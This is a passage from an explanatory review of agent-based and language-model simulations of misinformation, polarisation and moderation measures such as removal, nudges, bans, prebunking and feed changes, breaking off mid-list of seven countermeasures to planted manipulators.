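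A simpler rule turned influential extremists into readers who never post and influential moderates into broadcasters who never read. It reduced conflict when opinions were evenly spread, but increased it in a network where one camp's opinions lay between 0 and 0.3 and the other's between 0.7 and 1. The "moderates" in that network were still partisans, at about 0.3 and 0.7, and they no longer read the other side's posts.

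Disagreement and polarisation can also move in opposite directions. In a test network with two camps, when one camp neither posted nor read, disagreement almost vanished but polarisation reached its maximum. A platform that judged its moderation by the number of arguments between camps would have missed this rise in polarisation.

The benefit of making extreme users read more depends on how people react to their opponents. In the Poster-Observer model, reading an opponent always draws the reader closer. Under bounded confidence, a distant opinion has no effect, and in Coscia and Rossi's model it pushes the reader away. Coscia and Rossi cite a field experiment in which Republicans became more conservative after seeing liberal messages, while the corresponding shift among Democrats was not significant, so models may need different rules for different groups. The Poster-Observer model measures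 only polarisation and disagreement, so it would amplify a moderate user who posted falsehoods as readily as one who posted accurate news.

### Sharing for approval

Users in Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, do care whether an article is true, and they also care how others will react. They know an article's political message and how reliable it looks, but not whether it is true. They can share it, ignore it or publicly dislike it. The payoff from sharing is:

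u (if the article is true) or −c (if it contains misinformation) + κS − dD

S is the number of contacts who reshare the article, and D is the number who dislike it. The factors κ and d set how much these reactions matter. Disliking an article takes some effort and benefits the user only if the article contains misinformation. Because reshares are rewarding, each user becomes more willing to share when others are willing to share.

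Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which half of users lean left and half lean right, and a right-wing article has a one-third chance of being true. True articles always support the correct side, while misinformation supports either side at random. Right-leaning users put the chance that their side is correct at 0.75. By Bayes' rule, they give the article a (0.75 × 1/3) / (0.75 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3), or about 0.43, probability of being true. Left-leaning users give it a probability of 0.2.

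With u and c both at 1, the article's expected truth is worth 2 × 0.43 − 1 = −0.14 to a right-leaning user, which is not enough on its own to make them share it. If the feed shows the article only to right-leaning users and they all reshare it, their approval adds 0.25 and sharing becomes worthwhile. If the feed shows it to everyone, dislikes from the left cancel the approval from the right, and right-leaning users stop sharing. A platform that maximises engagement therefore shows the article only to people inclined to agree with it.

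In this model, segregation protects users from critics, which makes them less careful about what they share, but it also keeps articles from reaching other communities. Below some level of reliability, the protection outweighs the lost reach, so a fully segregated feed produces the most engagement. Above that level, a fully connected feed does. The level rises with opinion polarisation, so the platform puts more articles into segregated feeds in a more polarised society. Clusters protect claims in this model because critics are absent, whereas in Törnberg's model they do so because believers reinforce one another.

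The platform also adjusts its feed when a regulator removes misinformation. The table applies the formulas from the same example to several removal rates.

| Misinformation removed | Most engaging feed | Expected reach of a false article |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right-leaning users only | 50% of users |
| 20% | Right-leaning users only | 40% |
| 40% | Everyone | 60% |
| 60% | Everyone | 40% |
| 80% | Everyone | 20% |

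Removing 40% of misinformation is worse than removing none, because users know about the removals and trust the remaining articles more. Researchers call this extra trust the implied truth effect. The chance that a remaining article is true rises from 33% to about 45%. Left-leaning users still doubt these articles, but the approval they expect if everyone shares them now outweighs their doubts. The platform can then show the articles to both left- and right-leaning users without losing engagement.

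Acemoglu and colleagues examine three other kinds of regulation, each of which can also fail:

- Showing where an article comes from helps users check it, but people may relax if they assume that others have already checked. If each user has a 3/16 chance of spotting misinformation, the platform can raise engagement in the example from 50% to about 54% of users. Removing 3/16 of misinformation would instead cut its expected reach to about 41%. When checking is very effective, it works better than removal at the same rate.
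- A limit on the share of misinformation works up to a point. If the limit is too strict, the platform may prefer to break it and risk a fine, unless regulators audit often enough.
- A cap on how segregated feeds may be reduces the spread of unreliable articles, as long as the cap is not too tight. For reliable articles, regulators should leave the feed alone.

The outcome in this model is misinformation, since the regulator wants users' beliefs to be as close as possible to the truth. The removal rates at which the policy backfires are specific to this example. The result also depends on users knowing the removal rate and calculating correctly, the regulator never removing a true article, and the platform redesigning its feed for each article. If the platform in this example kept its feed segregated, removal would have only benefits.

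### Spreaders who move to another platform

Users who lose posts or accounts can also move to another platform. *An agent-based model of cross-platform information diffusion and moderation* (Murdock, Carley and Yağan, 2024) connects a simulation of Twitter, where users follow one another, to a simulation of Reddit, where they join communities with their own moderators. Posts contain items of information, some of them false, and the author's trust in each item on a scale from 0 to 1. Readers learn the items, and their own trust moves 5% of the way towards the author's. Each run covers two weeks in five-minute steps.

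On Twitter alone, moderation worked well. About 5% of ordinary users knew a given false item at the start. By the end, about 15% knew it without moderation, but only 6% did if the platform immediately removed false posts by users who believed them.

In the experiments with both platforms, 25 accounts spread true items and 25 spread false ones, all starting on the same platform. Each time a platform removed a user's post or blocked the user from posting, the program redirected some of that user's future visits to the other platform. When only Reddit moderated, about 56% of tweets contained misinformation, whether the accounts had started on Twitter or Reddit. When only Twitter moderated, the share was 29% if the accounts had started on Twitter and 34% if they had started on Reddit.

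Moderation by a single platform mostly left users of the other platform worse off than no moderation. When the spreaders started on Reddit and only Reddit moderated, awareness of false items rose across the two platforms combined. Information travelled faster on the simulated Twitter, where the most successful items reached 40–60% of users within a day, compared with 10–35% on Reddit, so Reddit's moderation pushed the spreaders towards a larger effective audience. The experiment's design probably adds to the harm in the simulation, because the accounts that spread true items had no posts removed and therefore no reason to move to the other platform.

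Murdock and colleagues then let half of the ordinary users visit both platforms. In most settings this improved awareness of true items relative to false ones, because people on the unmoderated platform could hear from the accurate accounts on the other. Reddit's users were an exception when the spreaders started there and only Reddit moderated. Spreaders who had moved to Twitter could still reach Reddit users who visited both platforms, and those users carried the false items back to Reddit.

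The Twitter simulation reproduces several patterns in 40 million real tweets, such as how many posts receive no response. Those checks cover ordinary posting, but the chance that a moderated user switches platform is an assumption. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studies users who did switch, moving from Twitter to Gettr after bans. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that a banned user with a large following takes some followers along.

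Murdock and colleagues measured awareness of misinformation and trust in it, but not polarisation. They also assigned ordinary users' knowledge and trust at random, so the simulated users do not cluster with people who share their beliefs. A spreader who moves to a partisan platform might find people who are easier to convince, or reach only those who already believe the claim. The threshold models suggest that the number of ties between those users and everyone else would then matter a great deal.

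## Simulations fitted to data from Twitter

A threshold model can show that an early response works better than a late one, but its steps have no fixed length, so a platform cannot use it to work out whether it has thirty minutes or a day to respond. Researchers can estimate that time by fitting a model to real posts. Much of this work uses Twitter (now X), whose posts researchers could once collect in bulk.

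### How quickly and how often a platform has to act

In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) started with 1.04 billion posts about the 2020 US election. Dozens of analysts had tracked false and misleading stories as they appeared, such as the rumour that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen made it invalid. Searches for 430 of these stories found 23 million posts. The team then looked for "events", bursts of posting that lasted at least an hour, using 5% of peak activity as the cutoff for the start and end of each burst. They found 544 events, and their model could reproduce 454 of them, which contained about 10.5 million posts.

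The model works in intervals of five minutes and has two equations:

expected posts(t) = exp[α + β v(t − 1)]

v(t) = v(t − 1) δ exp(−λt) + ln F(t − 1)

F is the combined number of followers of everyone who posted in an interval, and v is a running score of how much attention the story is getting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this score "virality", but it describes one story at one moment, whereas Törnberg's virality is a share of simulation runs. The parameters δ and λ make attention fade as people lose interest or have already seen the story. The background rate of posting depends on α, and β sets how strongly attention leads to new posts. Because of the logarithm, the latest audience multiplies the expected number of posts by F^β. If β were 0.5, an audience four times as large would double the expected number of posts.

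The team estimated the parameters separately for each event, then simulated all 454 events 500 times under each measure. Removal stops all posts about a story after a set delay. A circuit breaker, such as no longer recommending the story, multiplies the attention score by a number below 1. A nudge, such as a prompt to think about accuracy, reduces the number of followers who might share a post. A ban takes named accounts out of the simulation. The table gives the median reduction in posts and the 89% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 89% probability if the model is right.

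| Measure | Reduction in posts | 89% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every story after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9–94.4% |
| Remove every story after 4 hours | 55.6% | 50.7–59.2% |
| Circuit breaker of 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% | 39.4–49.8% |
| Nudge of 5% | 15.2% | 3–24.3% |
| Nudge of 10% | 26.4% | 18.1–33.5% |
| Nudge of 20% | 40.3% | 34–45.1% |
| Nudge of 40% | 55.6% | 50.9–59.0% |
| Ban 1,504 accounts | 30% (as printed) | 10.2–22.7% |
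| Ban verified accounts after three strikes | 12.7% | 2.3–23% |
| Modest package | 53.3% | 48.2–58.2% |
| Stronger package | 63.0% | 58.4–66.9% |

Removal prevents only later posts, so the first two rows also show how quickly the stories spread. About 6% of all the posts that the events would eventually produce appeared in the first half hour, and about 44% in the first four hours. Between those two points, each extra hour of delay let through about 11% of the total. Removal on this scale would also be crude, because the simulated platform blocks everything that matches the search terms for a story, which on a real platform would include posts debunking it.

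The circuit breaker appears to achieve nearly as much as removal, but its 10% cut is a large change because it applies to a logarithmic score. Suppose the people who post in one interval have a million followers between them. They add ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the attention score. Cutting this by 10% gives 12.4, the same as an audience of about 250,000. The circuit breaker is therefore equivalent to removing three quarters of the audience, while a 10% nudge leaves 900,000 people. Showing a story to 10% fewer people would be much closer to the nudge, so a platform that did this after four hours should expect a correspondingly smaller reduction.

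Nudges reduce posts by more than their nominal size because their effect compounds from one reshare to the next. But the effect tapers off as nudges get stronger, so doubling the nudge from 20% to 40% adds only about 15 percentage points to the reduction.

All of these figures assume that the platform acts on every event. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues let it act on only 20% of them, the benefit was much smaller. The model simulates each event separately, so stopping one story has no effect on any other, and a platform that acts on a random fifth of events can expect a fifth of the reduction. That is about 19% for removal after 30 minutes, 11% for removal after four hours and 9% for the circuit breaker. The result in any one period could be quite different, because a few events are far larger than the rest.

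A platform can therefore trade speed against coverage. One that removes stories after 30 minutes needs to catch about 59% of events to match one that takes four hours but catches them all. More careful checking could well be worthwhile if it doubled the delay but found several times as many false stories.

### Bans and combined measures

The simulated ban covered the 1,504 accounts whose posts the team could no longer retrieve in late January 2021, after Twitter had removed several repeat spreaders following the attack on the US Capitol. The article gives a median reduction of 30% with an interval of 10.2–22.7%, which cannot both be right because the median is outside the interval. Most of the other medians are near the middle of their intervals, which here would be about 16%. That would make the ban comparable to a nudge of 5%, but the article compares it to a nudge of 10%, so either the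 median or the interval could be the misprint.

Under the three-strikes rule, the platform bans an account once it has taken part in three separate false stories. Retweets and quotations count as strikes, to stop large accounts from amplifying posts from small, disposable ones. A user who quoted three false stories to correct them would presumably also be banned. Extending the rule beyond verified accounts had a pronounced effect only when it covered accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers, which would mean banning tens of thousands of users.

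Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that no single measure works well enough at a realistic strength, but that several modest ones do so together. Their modest package has four parts:

- A circuit breaker reduces the attention score by 10% after two hours, for 5% of content.
- The platform removes a fifth of that content after four hours.
- A nudge reduces sharing by 10%.
- The 1,504 accounts stay banned, and the three-strikes rule applies to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers.

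The package cuts posts by 53.3%, and nearly all of that reduction must come from the nudge and the bans. The circuit breaker applies to one event in twenty and removal to one in a hundred, so even if both worked perfectly and immediately, they would prevent only about 5% of posts on average. The result is therefore weak evidence for software that detects individual false posts, except that the platform would still need some way to count strikes.

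The stronger package doubles the nudge, the reach of the circuit breaker and the size of its cut. It also halves the response times and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000. Together, these changes add less than ten percentage points.

### What a model without a network leaves out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues included follower counts in their model but left out the network of who followed whom, because Twitter's feed algorithm determined which posts people saw and the network would not have shown how posts travelled. They also treat sharing as a simple contagion, since a user can retweet a post after seeing it once, but they acknowledge that belief often spreads differently.

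The model has no network, so clustering cannot affect its results. Ten accounts with 100,000 followers each count as an audience of a million, whether they share all of their followers or none. In an echo chamber, many of those followers would be the same people. If the platform banned one of the ten accounts, its followers would still hear the story from the other nine, but the model would reduce the audience to 900,000. It therefore probably overstates the benefit of bans in tightly clustered groups. The fitted parameters reflect the polarised America of 2020, since they come from posts made there, but the model provides no way to vary that polarisation and measure its effect.

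As a check, the team ran the model without any intervention. It produced 10.8 million posts (interval 9.8–11.7 million), compared with 10.4 million in the data. This is closer to calibration than to validation, because the team had fitted the parameters to the same events and kept only events whose real total lay within the model's own interval. They also left out the false claims about Dominion voting software, which were heavily discussed for long periods. The results apply to short bursts that spread from follower to follower, and may not apply to a narrative that the news media sustain for weeks.

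About a quarter of engagement came after a story's largest burst. The size of that burst strongly predicted the amount of later discussion, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect moderation to reduce both by similar percentages, provided that moderation does not change the relationship between them.

### A simulated feed with limited space

In the model, other accounts do not share more to make up for a banned one. Such compensation is easier to study in a simulation with individual users, each of whom chooses what to share from a feed. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) built such a simulator, SimSoM, in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) had described an early version in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, after retracting a still earlier paper on that model because of an error in its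 analysis.

Each SimSoM user has a feed that holds the 15 most recent messages from the accounts the user follows. At each step, an active user either writes a new message or reshares one from the feed, with equal probability. The chance of choosing message m from the feed is:

P(m) = a(m) e(m) r(m) / (the sum of a × e × r over all messages in the feed)

Here a is the message's appeal, from 0 to 1, e is the number of times the user's friends have shared it, and r is its recency. A message with an appeal of 0.2 that three friends have shared is as likely to be chosen as an equally recent message with an appeal of 0.6 that one friend has shared. Recency falls from 0.67 after one step in the feed to 0.37 after ten, so age alone roughly halves a message's chances.

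Every message also has a quality score, which represents properties such as accuracy, but the formula does not use it. A false message therefore spreads as well as an equally appealing true one. Because a feed has only 15 places, messages compete for them. When a platform removes a message, another takes its place and may be of no higher quality.

Truong and colleagues ran the model on a network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts, which formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning cluster. They added about 500 fake accounts that posted only low-quality messages. When each real user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, the average quality of messages in users' feeds fell by more than half. At that rate, a typical user follows about 50 fake accounts and 180 real ones.

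Truong and colleagues tested whether the political clusters made the network more vulnerable by comparing it with three versions whose ties they had shuffled. One version kept only the clusters, one kept only the very popular accounts, and one kept neither. Very popular accounts made the damage worse, but clusters made no significant difference. Truong and colleagues measured quality relative to a scenario without fake accounts, so the result suggests that removing all the fake accounts would help about as much in a clustered network as in an unclustered one.

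This holds because users in both clusters were equally likely to follow the fake accounts. When the fake accounts concentrated on one political camp, average quality was higher than when they sought followers across the whole network. Their messages circulated within the densely connected camp until they went out of date, and had little effect on the rest of the network. A platform that looked only at the overall average could miss that one camp's feeds were getting worse.

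The contrast with Törnberg's model comes from the type of contagion. In SimSoM, a message can spread through a single contact, and further shares by friends only make this more likely. A false message therefore doesn't need to reach a critical mass inside a cluster before it can spread to outsiders.

### Banning spreaders afterwards and during the run

*If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) fitted an extended version of SimSoM to 819,952 Italian posts and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The data cover 74,234 Twitter users over about 306 days, from December 2020 to November 2021. Posts counted as low-quality if they linked to websites that NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sources, rated poorly.

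The simulator fitted to Twitter data differs from the original in several ways. The feed includes trending posts from accounts that a user does not follow. Most users are barely active, while a few post a great deal. About 18% of users mainly produce low-quality content and the other 82% mainly produce better content. Users at either extreme prefer to reshare content similar in quality to their own, while those in between are less selective. An optimisation program adjusted the activity settings until the simulated data resembled the real posts, and a search through 5,040 combinations set the mix of high- and low-quality content.

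| | Real data | Simulation (average of 50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 74,234 | 72,915 |
| Posts and reshares | 819,952 | 973,539 |
| Reshares as a share of all activity | 45.3% | 42.3% |
| Actions by the median user | 1 | 3 |
| Median time from a post to its first reshare | 6 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The simulation matches the overall mix of activity well but is far too slow. Verdolotti and colleagues point out that this matters little for their results, which use daily totals over four months. But the slowness means the simulator cannot compare removal after thirty minutes with removal after four hours, even though they cite an audit in which even moderate takedown delays greatly reduced the effect of moderation.

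In a more demanding check, the team tested whether the model concentrates influence in a few users to the same extent as Twitter did. They used four methods to rank the worst spreaders, then deleted users from the records one at a time in ranked order. The remaining low-quality resharing fell at a similar rate in the real and simulated data. This comes closer to validation because they had not tuned the model to reproduce these declines.

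Influence was very concentrated. In the real data, the top five spreaders accounted for about 65% of low-quality reshares one day after a reference date and about 40% at 120 days. The comparison involved no ban, so the decline must reflect ordinary turnover among spreaders. A list of accounts to ban would therefore gradually go out of date even if nobody reacted to the bans.

For the main experiment, Verdolotti and colleagues generated 30 networks of 50,000 users and tested two versions of a ban on each. In the retrospective version, they ran the simulation without moderation, then deleted everything the top five spreaders had done from day 186 onwards. Studies of historical data usually estimate the effect of a ban this way. In the live version, the platform banned the same number of top spreaders on day 186 and hid their content from all feeds, and the simulation continued for another 120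 days. Testing both versions on the same networks kept the large differences between networks from affecting the comparison.

| How the team chose the five users | Fall in low-quality share, posts deleted afterwards | Fall in low-quality share, live ban |
|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index | 7.5 percentage points | 5.9 |
| Machine-learning classifier | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Count of low-credibility reshares | 0.6 | 0.5 |
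| Centrality among users who reshare similar content | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The TASH-Index adapts the h-index, which researchers use to rank scientists by their citations. A scientist with ten papers that have at least ten citations each has an h-index of 10. The TASH-Index scores users by how widely others reshare their posts, and gives recent activity more weight.

Compensation reduced the predicted benefit by about 21% for the TASH-Index and about 12% for the classifier, though the evidence for the classifier is borderline (p = 0.05). For the other two methods, the retrospective and live results did not differ significantly, probably because the banned users had so little influence that there was little to replace. The choice of accounts to ban mattered much more than compensation. A live ban based on the TASH-Index had about twelve times the benefit of one based on a count of reshares.

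The loss was larger when the team counted connections between users. Deleting the posts afterwards removed 36% of the links along which one user reshared another's low-quality content, but the live ban removed only 11%, so over two thirds of the predicted reduction disappeared. Much of the low-quality content spread through new links instead, even though its share of all activity fell.

For example, suppose a user would have reshared ten posts, of which four were low-quality posts by a banned account, two were low-quality posts by others and four were accurate. Deleting the banned account's posts afterwards leaves six reshares, two of them low-quality, or 33%. In a live ban, the user still reshares ten posts, replacing the banned account's four with others. If two of those replacements are low-quality, four of the ten reshares are low-quality, or 40%.

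Two features of the model make this kind of replacement likely. Users' activity does not depend on what is in their feeds, so followers of a banned account keep resharing at the same rate. Real followers might lose interest and post less, in which case the model overstates compensation. Extreme users also prefer content of similar quality, so they turn to other low-quality sources. This preference is the closest the model comes to polarisation, and one would expect more compensation among more committed users. However, Verdolotti and colleagues kept the strength of the preference fixed, so the experiment does not test this.

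Compensation could also be larger in reality than in the simulation, where banned users cannot open new accounts or take their followers to another platform. The 21% estimate is for five bans in one kind of simulated network, and the team had no record of a real ban to test it against. They suggest treating estimates from historical data as an upper limit on what a ban will achieve.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues in effect assume the opposite, that users do not replace the reshares lost to a ban. In their model, a ban shrinks the audience, a smaller audience produces fewer posts, and those posts reach even fewer people, so the loss multiplies. The true effect of a ban depends on how many of the lost reshares users replace, which neither team could measure.

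### Changing the feed or changing the user

In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a model of the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 to compare several prompts and feed settings, which leave every account in place. The model divides accounts into "leaders", such as politicians and news outlets, and the users who retweet them. The full data contain 583 leaders and 2.7 million users. The team kept only accounts that were active in every month of a calendar year, which left 75 to 90 leaders and about 7,400 to 9,400 users at a time.

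The model predicts how often a user will retweet a leader in the coming month by multiplying three quantities:

expected retweets = posts seen × share of them from this leader × chance of retweeting each one

The number of posts a user sees depends on how much the user retweeted in the previous month. The share of those posts that comes from each leader represents the feed algorithm. It rises with the number of posts the leader publishes and with the leader's popularity among users with similar tastes. The probability that the user retweets a leader's post represents the user's own behaviour. It equals the fraction of the leader's posts that the user retweeted in the previous month, raised to a power δ. Someone who retweeted 4 of a newspaper's 100 posts has a retweet probability of 0.04 if δ is 1, and 0.2 if δ is 0.5. If that person sees 300 posts, 10% of them from the newspaper, the model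 predicts six retweets of the newspaper's posts when δ is 0.5.

Pisani and colleagues fitted six parameters to each of 55 months. In every month except March 2020, when the COVID-19 outbreak upset people's habits, the model described users' retweets better than repeating the previous month's pattern did. It also followed changes in the debate as a whole, with correlations with the real data of 0.86 for the number of retweets, 0.85 for the diversity of leaders each user retweeted, and 0.61 for segregation. Because the team fitted the parameters to the same months, these figures measure how well the model describes the past, not how well it would predict the effect of a new policy.

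Pisani and colleagues tested two measures aimed at users. Prebunking shows people short videos about common manipulation techniques before they encounter them. Accuracy prompts ask people to think about whether content is true before they share it. The team took the sizes of both effects from earlier experiments and applied them only to posts from leaders that fact-checkers had listed as untrustworthy. If users had an average 20% chance of retweeting a post from such a leader, prebunking would lower that chance to about 15% and accuracy prompts to 18%.

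They also tested a chronological feed, which shows users posts only from leaders they retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how much each leader publishes. Finally, they designed their own feed, which gives less weight to how similar users are and to how often leaders post. The table shows the average changes when everyone receives the measure.

| Measure | Retweets per user per month | Diversity of leaders retweeted | Segregation |
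|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | −1.6 | −0.001 | No clear change |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | No clear change |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| The team's own feed | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

Diversity is the effective number of leaders among whom a user divides their retweets, as a share of all leaders. With about 80 leaders, a gain of 0.012 means roughly one more leader per user. The real gain might be closer to two, since the model shrinks differences in diversity to about half their true size. Segregation is the modularity of the network of leaders, which is high when leaders fall into groups whose audiences barely overlap.

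The chronological feed reduced segregation in every simulation when all users had it, and in 86% of simulations when only a tenth of them did. Users spread their attention more evenly over the leaders they already retweeted. They did not discover new ones, because users in the model cannot retweet a leader they ignored the month before. Engagement fell slightly, and it also fell in a field experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram.

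Pisani and colleagues conclude that, among these measures, changing what people see improves the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the feed changes affect all leaders and the behavioural measures affect only the untrustworthy ones. None of their three outcomes measures misinformation. Prebunking looks like a failure when judged by segregation, which it was never meant to reduce.

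The prebunking result does bear on misinformation. In the model, prebunking changes neither what users see nor how they respond to trustworthy leaders, so the average loss of 1.6 retweets per user must consist entirely of retweets of untrustworthy leaders. The table lists this as a loss of engagement, but it is the intended effect of prebunking. The same reasoning applies to the smaller effect of accuracy prompts.

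It does not apply to the chronological feed, which changes every leader's exposure. This feed gives more space to accounts that post very often, so it could increase the reach of an unreliable outlet that publishes all day. Lower segregation also does not guarantee that false claims will spread less. In Törnberg's model, a claim spreads most at an intermediate level of clustering, so loosening the ties of a very closed group could help the claim spread beyond it. Pisani and colleagues cannot test this, because each simulated month starts from the real data for the month before and users do not influence one another within the month. The simulated leaders also do not adapt their posts to the new feed.

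Anna Gausen, Wayne Luk and Ce Guo studied misinformation and polarisation together by comparing four feed algorithms in an agent-based model calibrated with Twitter data. Their doctoral training centre, UKRI Safe and Trusted AI, reported in *Paper by Anna Gausen on 'Using Agent-Based Modelling to Evaluate the Impact'* (2023) that algorithms that increase engagement can lead to echo chambers and polarisation. The comparison concerns what different feeds would do, not what Twitter's feed did. Gausen, Guo and Luk make this distinction in *An Approach to Sociotechnical Transparency of Social Media Algorithms Using Agent-Based Modelling*, where they extend the model to estimate which signals the platform's actual algorithm favours.

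### Where polarisation enters the fitted models

Only one of these models treats polarisation as something that the researcher can set, and it does not test a moderation policy.

| Model | What the researchers tested | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Removal, circuit breakers, nudges and bans | Absent: the model has no network and no opinions |
| Truong and colleagues | Tactics of fake accounts | Varied: the network has political clusters or loses them through shuffling |
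| Verdolotti and colleagues | Bans of five accounts | Not varied: extreme users' preference for similar content stays fixed |
| Pisani and colleagues | Prebunking, accuracy prompts and feed changes | Measured as an outcome: segregation |
| Gausen and colleagues | Four feed algorithms | Measured as an outcome |

To test how network polarisation changes the effect of moderation, one could run the live ban of Verdolotti and colleagues on the political network of Truong and colleagues, first with its two clusters intact and then with its ties shuffled. The result is hard to predict. In a tight cluster, followers of a banned account may have many similar sources in their feeds, which would make compensation easier. But if the cluster depends on a few very popular accounts for its false stories, the same ban could leave its members with much less to share.

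## Simulations whose users are language models

In the simulations described so far, a formula determines whether a user shares a post, and the post is just one or two numbers, such as an appeal score or a political position. Some newer simulations give the post's text to a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use its response to determine what the user does.

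### How such a simulation runs

Each simulated user starts as a persona, a short description that may include age, job, party and interests. A program tracks who follows whom and what everyone has posted. On each user's turn, the program writes a prompt that combines the persona, a record of what the user has said or done (the user's memory) and the posts in the user's feed. It then asks the language model to choose an action, such as posting, sharing, flagging a post or following someone. The program carries out the action, which changes what other users see on their next turn. Often the same model chooses every user's actions, so users differ only in their personas and histories.

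When language models play the users, researchers don't have to decide in advance how well a measure works. Lomasto and colleagues had to assume that a warned user changes opinion only 10% of the time. With a language model, a researcher can place the wording of a real warning under a post and count how many simulated users still share it. But nobody knows what rule the language model applies, so its results can't be explained with arithmetic, as a threshold model's can.

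MOSAIC, a simulator that Liu, Le and colleagues presented in 2025, uses personas and a social network to compare fact-checking by a third party, by the community of users, and by both together. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, list it among the simulations in which measures such as fact-checking reduced misinformation or polarisation. But falsehoods spread more slowly in MOSAIC than researchers commonly observe among people, which makes it harder to judge how much fact-checking would achieve on a real platform. Suppose people reshare each false post 1.2 times on average, and simulated users only 1.05 times. A fact-check that cut resharing by a tenth would lower the simulated rate to 0.945, so every chain would die out, but it would lower the human rate only to 1.08, so the falsehood could keep spreading.

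*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier simulation by Li and colleagues, whose users differed in age, gender and personality. Labelling posts with accuracy scores and blocking particular influencers both reduced the spread of misinformation, but encouraging comments had no significant effect. The first two measures worked especially well in networks where a few accounts have very many ties. This fits the results for simulated bans on Italian Twitter, where the choice of accounts mattered most.

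### Echo chambers on a minimal platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether a different platform design could prevent echo chambers from forming. They took 500 personas from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and had a language model add occupations and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. No rule based on party determined whom users followed. Each user's feed held ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they did not follow.

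Users nevertheless sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which subtracts the number of ties within groups from the number between groups and divides the result by the total. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so only about 8% of ties crossed party lines. Attention was also very concentrated, with the top tenth of users having 75–80% of all followers and a tenth of posts receiving 90% of reposts. Strong partisans had slightly more followers than other users, but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers (a correlation of 0.11). Two other language models produced the same general patterns.

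The team then tested six changes to the platform, in stronger forms than a company would probably adopt, so that the results could serve as upper limits on the changes' effects.

| Change | Segregation by party | Followers of the most-followed user | Extra influence of strong partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | E–I index of −0.84 | 203 | Slight |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | Not reduced | 56 | Increased |
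| Give popular posts less visibility | No measurable effect | 132 | No measurable effect |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little effect | 188 | Little effect |
| Favour posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | Reduced to −0.74 | 168 | Substantially reduced |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect | 190 | Little effect |
| Hide biographies | Little effect | 192 | Little effect |

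Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts raised the share of ties between parties from about 8% to 13%. This gain is modest and uncertain, since one of the five runs without any change also ended at about 13%. The measure also made attention slightly more unequal, because a narrow set of high-scoring posts took up much of the space. The chronological feed had the largest effect on inequality, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0 means everyone has the same number of followers and 1 means one user has them all. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in a chronological feed, which would explain why partisans gained influence.

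They conclude that these problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm, but the basic version of their platform uses one to fill half of each feed with popular posts from strangers. The chronological feed is a better test because it doesn't rank posts by popularity. Segregation persisted with that feed, which supports their conclusion about echo chambers. But attention became much less concentrated, so the ranking probably caused a good part of that concentration.

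None of the six changes removes or checks posts, and the simulation does not record which posts are false. It is relevant to moderation because its users readily chose like-minded accounts. If real users do the same, followers of a banned account may find a similar one. However, the simulated users may favour like-minded accounts more than real people do. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) cites a study by Chang and colleagues which found that language models generate networks with a realistic structure but overestimate how far people choose their contacts by politics.

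### A few manipulators and seven countermeasures

In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) kept the network fixed and planted users who tried to divide it. Every user has an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness and a level of activity. At each step the program picks one user, and more active users are more likely to be picked. A language model writes a post expressing that user's opinion, and each follower reads it and revises their own.

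The study measures polarisation as the variance of opinions. Since the variance is zero when everyone agrees, even on an extreme view, the study also records how far opinions lie from zero on average.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues turned two, four or six users into manipulators by moving them to the extreme of the side they already leaned towards and making them more active and more stubborn. In the harsher version, manipulators never changed their minds. The more manipulators there were, the faster and further polarisation rose. Manipulators did more damage when the program spread them over large, moderate communities on both sides and picked well-connected members of each than when it chose the users with the most followers. They also had more influence in networks with clearer communities and more agreement between neighbours.

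In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, by contrast, political clusters made no significant difference to the harm from fake accounts. The two studies measure different harms. Low-quality posts can lower the average quality of feeds equally in clustered and unclustered networks, while a campaign to drive two camps apart is more effective when users are already clustered into those camps.

The countermeasures fall into two groups. Two are reactive, and assign selected users to act as moderators:

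- Neutral moderators keep an opinion of zero and post neutral content.
- Contrarian moderators take the extreme position opposite to the prevailing opinion among their neighbours.

The other five are proactive, and change the conditions for everyone:

- The platform shows users neutral posts from outside the network, much as it might recommend neutral news.
- It adds randomly chosen earlier posts to the feed.
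- It gives each user some new, randomly chosen accounts to follow.
- It filters posts by users whose opinions are beyond 0.5 in either direction, so that each recipient has a 50% chance of ignoring them.
- It raises everyone's activity.

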